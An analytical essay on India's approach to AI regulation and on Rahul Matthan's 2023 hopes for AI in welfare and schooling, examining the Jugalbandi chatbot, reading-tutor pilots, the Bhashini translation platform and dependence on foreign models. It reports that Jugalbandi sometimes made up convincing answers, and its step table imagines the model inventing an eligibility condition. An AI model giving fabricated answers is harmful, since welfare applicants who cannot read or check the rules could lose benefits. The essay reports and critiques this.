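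The government defended this position for only a few months. In December 2025 it told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. In February 2026 it made binding rules on deepfakes that require platforms to remove flagged AI-generated content within three hours of an order from a court or competent authority. By April officials expected a new government group on AI to push for a legal framework covering developers of language models. One of them said such companies "must be held accountable" (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In July Krishnan said the time had probably come to look at separate legislation (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

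Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper on regulation within a month. He put primary responsibility for AI's risks on industry and said that law alone could not regulate the technology, as The New Indian Express reported in *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). "We have to bring a techno-legal solution," he said. Matthan also uses the term "techno-legal", but by then it was common in official documents. Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that the risks now justified a law.

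Sector regulators have continued to follow the approach Matthan recommended. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that the telecom regulator released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom systems on 30 October 2026.

Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry blamed the latest advances in AI for the consultation paper's delay. Matthan had warned in 2023 that the technology would advance faster than anyone could write rules for it. But no Indian sector regulator supervises these advanced models, and his proposal did not say who should.

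## Language models as a way to reach more Indians with public services

Matthan's column of 5 April 2023, *Inflection Point*, explained what he hoped India would gain from AI, a week before he advised the country to regulate it lightly. The column reports a speech that Nandan Nilekani had just given in Bangalore at an event held by People+AI, a group that promotes AI for public benefit. Nilekani co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar. At another event, led by People+AI and his non-profit foundation, EkStep, he predicted that India would become the world's capital of AI use cases, according to BQ Prime's *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World*.

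In Matthan's account, Nilekani predicted that people would look back on this moment in AI as the next big turning point in India's digital transformation. DPI had left some problems unsolved, and two technologies had matured in time to help solve them. Generative AI let people get information through ordinary conversation, and Bhashini, India's public AI system for translating between Indian languages, would remove the language barrier. People who could not read would be able to use AI by talking to it. Nilekani and Bhojwani (2023) made a similar case that December in *Unlocking India's Potential with AI*, noting that people who can't read must rely on others to find out what welfare they qualify for.

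The examples and the endorsement were Matthan's own. He trusted the forecast because he had heard Nilekani make two others that came true. In 2005 Nilekani had predicted the move from desktop software to the cloud, and in 2017 he had said that Indians would be rich in data before they were rich in money. Two correct forecasts are a short track record, and in 2017 Nilekani was also presenting the consent-based data-sharing system that India later built. Matthan reported that this system covered 1.1 billion accounts and had processed over 5 million requests, or about one for every 220 accounts, so its use was low relative to its coverage.

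### A question about a pension

Matthan's main example was Jugalbandi, an Indian project that uses GPT models to answer citizens' questions about government schemes over messaging apps. According to Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access*, villagers in Biwan, in the northern state of Haryana, first tried it in early April 2023, so the service had barely started when Matthan wrote about it.

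Suppose a woman of 59 asks aloud in Hindi whether she can get an old-age pension. The national scheme requires her to be 60. The language models come from AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the GPT model runs on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The steps follow Microsoft's description, but the errors are hypothetical.

| Step | What should happen | What could go wrong |
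|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | An AI4Bharat model writes down her question | "Unsath" (59) loses its first syllable and becomes "sath" (60) |
| Translation into English | Bhashini translates the text | The local name of a scheme becomes a vague phrase |
| Search | The GPT model finds the relevant scheme | The right document is missing or out of date |
| Answer | The GPT model phrases a reply | It invents a condition to fill a gap |
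| Translation into Hindi | A translation model converts the reply | "And" becomes "or" between two conditions |
| Text to speech | She hears the reply on WhatsApp | She mishears a figure and can't read the text to check it |

Small error rates add up over six steps. If each step were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). At 99% per step, it would be right about 94% of the time. These estimates are rough, because some errors are harmless and a language model can often interpret a garbled question correctly.

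Missing documents were probably a bigger problem at first. Microsoft reported that Jugalbandi covered 10 of India's 22 official languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 government programmes, or less than 1%. In *Microsoft-backed group aims to bridge language gap with AI assistant*, Soni and Malik (2023) reported for Reuters that the bot sometimes made up convincing answers and that organisations often lacked the staff or expertise to supply it with data. Pratyush Kumar, a leader of AI4Bharat, said that people needed to try the models and flag their errors. But people who ask the bot because they can't read the rules will struggle to notice its errors.

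The villagers Microsoft described often had help. Volunteers introduced the service, and a young farmer, Abdullah Khan, used it to look up schemes for other farmers. Vandna, an 18-year-old student, typed a question about scholarships and received a list, then the eligibility rules and required documents for one of them. She applied in mid-April and was still waiting for a decision when Microsoft published its account. Soni and Malik described her case as an example of the bot helping a student get a scholarship.

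Matthan had written that "every last person in the country" would be able to use the service by speaking into an app, but about 40% of India's 1.2 billion mobile subscribers had no smartphone in 2021, according to the ABA Journal. Gram Vaani, the social enterprise whose volunteers were testing Jugalbandi, already had three million users on its voice service for basic phones.

### Opportunity or threat

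Matthan argued that other countries saw AI as a threat because it might take jobs or exclude people, while India could use it to speed up its development, as it had used DPI. The best argument for this view is that many Indians now get so little help that even an imperfect chatbot could be much better. Without one, the villagers in Biwan had to queue at a service centre, and some truck drivers paid middlemen to deal with their licences.

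How much the chatbot helps depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Suppose a pension is worth ₹12,000 a year and a wasted trip to the office costs ₹500. If the chatbot wrongly tells the woman of 59 that she qualifies, she loses ₹500. If it wrongly tells a woman of 60 that she doesn't, she may lose ₹12,000 every year without finding out. She is no worse off if she would never have asked anyone else, but she loses the pension because of the chatbot if she would otherwise have gone to the service centre, which is a good reason to keep the centres open.

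Matthan overstated the contrast between India and other countries, since the signatories of the Indian open letter had raised the same fear about jobs two days earlier. Technology that helps farmers in Haryana may still put call-centre workers in Bengaluru out of work.

Matthan acknowledged that AI decisions could be biased and that conversational AI would raise privacy problems, which India would have to address as it used AI more. He did not mention wrong answers as a concern, or explain how bias or privacy problems would affect his examples. To get a useful answer about welfare, a person may have to reveal her income, caste or illness in a conversation that passes through Meta's WhatsApp and Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said that Azure helped keep the data secure.

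### Reading lessons

His second example was teaching. He wrote that AI had made it "relatively trivial" to build systems that adapt to each pupil in the pupil's own language. He also wrote that a pilot in the "Kuthulam district" of Tamil Nadu was having "considerable success", but gave no results. Tamil Nadu has no district of that name, so he probably meant Kuthalam, an area within Mayiladuthurai district.

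The pilot was probably part of Mozhigal, a Tamil Nadu reading programme that began in March 2023. Matthan's *Learing to Read* (the spelling is his site's) describes how it works. A child reads a passage aloud to a computer, which compares the recording with the text and identifies the syllables she finds difficult. The software then gives her words and sentences to practise and adjusts them as she improves. Matthan wrote that the state had offered this to over 900,000 children in more than 6,000 schools and that their reading speed had improved remarkably, but again he gave no test scores. *Mozhigal 2.0*, a page by GoodWorkLabs, a contractor on the project, lists the number of schools and the software's features as achievements but reports no gains in learning.

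EkStep, Nilekani's foundation, supplied the technology for Mozhigal and develops AXL, a reading and mathematics tool. Its page *Let's help every child to read* reports "dramatic improvements" for most children after six to nine weeks. The page gives no scores or comparison group, and children usually learn something in nine weeks of school anyway. A newer page, *Let's help every child read and do math*, describes AXL as active, piloting or in discussion in 11 states, "reaching close to 16,000 schools". That wording does not show how many of the schools use it.

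Other Indian programmes have published better evidence. IndiaAI Mission's *Casebook on Real-World Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026) reports that 135 pupils in a Delhi trial of an American reading tutor made about ten months' progress in five months. It includes scores but no comparison group. In Andhra Pradesh, a study led by the economist Michael Kremer found that pupils using adaptive software gained 1.9 additional years of learning in 17 months, according to the education non-profit CSF. The registration for the randomised trials there, *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India*, lists mathematics as the subject, so the result supports adaptive teaching in general but can't be credited to Mozhigal.

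Writing the program may be "relatively trivial", but such results also depend on the harder task of getting it used twice a week in thousands of schools. The Andhra Pradesh government hired field staff to help run the computer labs. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, argue that learning platforms often underperform at scale because of conditions in schools, even when the technology works. In 2022 fewer than half of India's schools had a computer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How AI helps to bridge learning gaps in Indian schools*.

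### Foreign models and unreliable answers

In March 2023, the novelist and columnist Chetan Bhagat warned in *The real AIpocalypse* that relying on Western AI was itself a danger (Bhagat, 2023). He argued that ChatGPT favoured information from the English-speaking world, and that Western AI could become a means of controlling India in a "digital colonization". He wanted India to build its own models and to treat advanced chip facilities as almost as important as roads and airports.

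Jugalbandi shows why he was worried. It used Indian models for speech and translation but depended on an American model to find and phrase the answer, and the supplier could raise its prices, change the model or withdraw access. The bias Bhagat described matters less here, because the answers are supposed to come from Indian government documents. His remedy also goes further than this service needs, because developers can replace the GPT model without building a chip industry if another model does the job well enough.

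That has become easier. By November 2026, Digital India, the government's digital programme, had announced that Bhashini offered open-source models from the Indian company Sarvam. Nilekani now stresses cost, and said in March 2026 that AI must be affordable in rupees rather than dollars (Business Today, 2026). An Indian model would reduce dependence on American companies, but its output could still include pension rules that don't exist.

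Banerjee, who had doubted in 2023 that language models could reason, made that objection in The India Forum's *When Machines Imagine* (2025). He accepted that AI could make welfare information far more accessible in local languages. But he thought public-facing uses carried serious risks, even with human supervision, because the systems rarely come with a guarantee of how often they will be right. Developers usually test them on data similar to their training data, while real users have different accents, phones and questions. Even when the overall error rate is 3%, the rate for a minority group can be much higher. He thought AI was, for now, best suited to exploratory research and to users trained in critical thinking.

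The users Matthan had in mind, such as villagers asking about a pension, usually can't check a model's answers the way an experienced lawyer like him can. In *Learning to Read*, written more than two years after ChatGPT's release, he admitted that he had grown frustrated with generative AI. He had expected it to do his research and write his articles, but he found himself checking everything it produced and usually discarding it.

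Clerks and middlemen don't offer guarantees either, so waiting for a perfect system would leave many people with the poor service they have now. Nilekani said that people forgive human errors far more readily than machine errors, according to Entrepreneur India's *The hype levels are unprecedented… we need a reality check on AI* (2025). The sensible comparison is between the chatbot's error rate and the clerk's, which requires measuring both. Banerjee also asked for careful measurement and monitoring after launch.

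### Use and benefit by December 2026

In August 2023, an opinion article in The Hindu (2023) still described Jugalbandi as a pilot, but predicted that such a service could improve the economic well-being of millions. The public record of its results seems to stop that year, so it is unclear what became of the project. That record has no figures for how many people used Jugalbandi regularly, how often its answers were right, or how many people received a benefit because of it.

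Bhashini has grown since the end of 2024, when it supported 17 languages and handled over 100 million inferences (runs of an AI model) a month (Harshit, 2025). By February 2026 it offered voice services in 22 languages and text services in 36, and had completed over 4 billion inferences, according to PIB's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026), a government note. The total had passed 11 billion by December, according to IANS's *India's BHASHINI gains global recognition through UNDP Atlas of Innovation listing* (2026). That suggests roughly 700 million a month during 2026, about seven times the 2024 rate.

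These numbers show heavy use, but not how many people used the services, because one spoken question to a service like Jugalbandi can require four inferences for speech and translation alone. They also don't show whether the translations were accurate or whether anyone got what they needed. Similarly, the government note on the chatbot that gave pilgrims directions in 11 languages at the 2025 Maha Kumbh festival lists languages and features but no results. NeGD's *VoicERA Launched on BHASHINI National Infrastructure at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) announces an open-source set of voice tools, which may help developers build more such services.

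Language coverage is still uneven. Amitabh Nag, Bhashini's chief executive, said in December 2026 that the project had begun with no data for some languages. Its workers showed people pictures and recorded them describing what they saw, according to IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026). State governments now run their own collection campaigns, including one in Goa for Konkani.

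Nilekani has become more cautious about how quickly AI will be adopted. In February 2026 he discussed AI with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at a summit where Matthan led the conversation. Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) summarised the message as slow adoption despite fast technical progress, with wider use depending on policy, institutions and trust. It is hard to say whether Nilekani's 2023 forecast has come true, because it had no deadline or measure of success. A fair test of a welfare chatbot would be to offer it in randomly chosen villages and, a year later, compare how many eligible people were receiving their pensions in villages with and without it.
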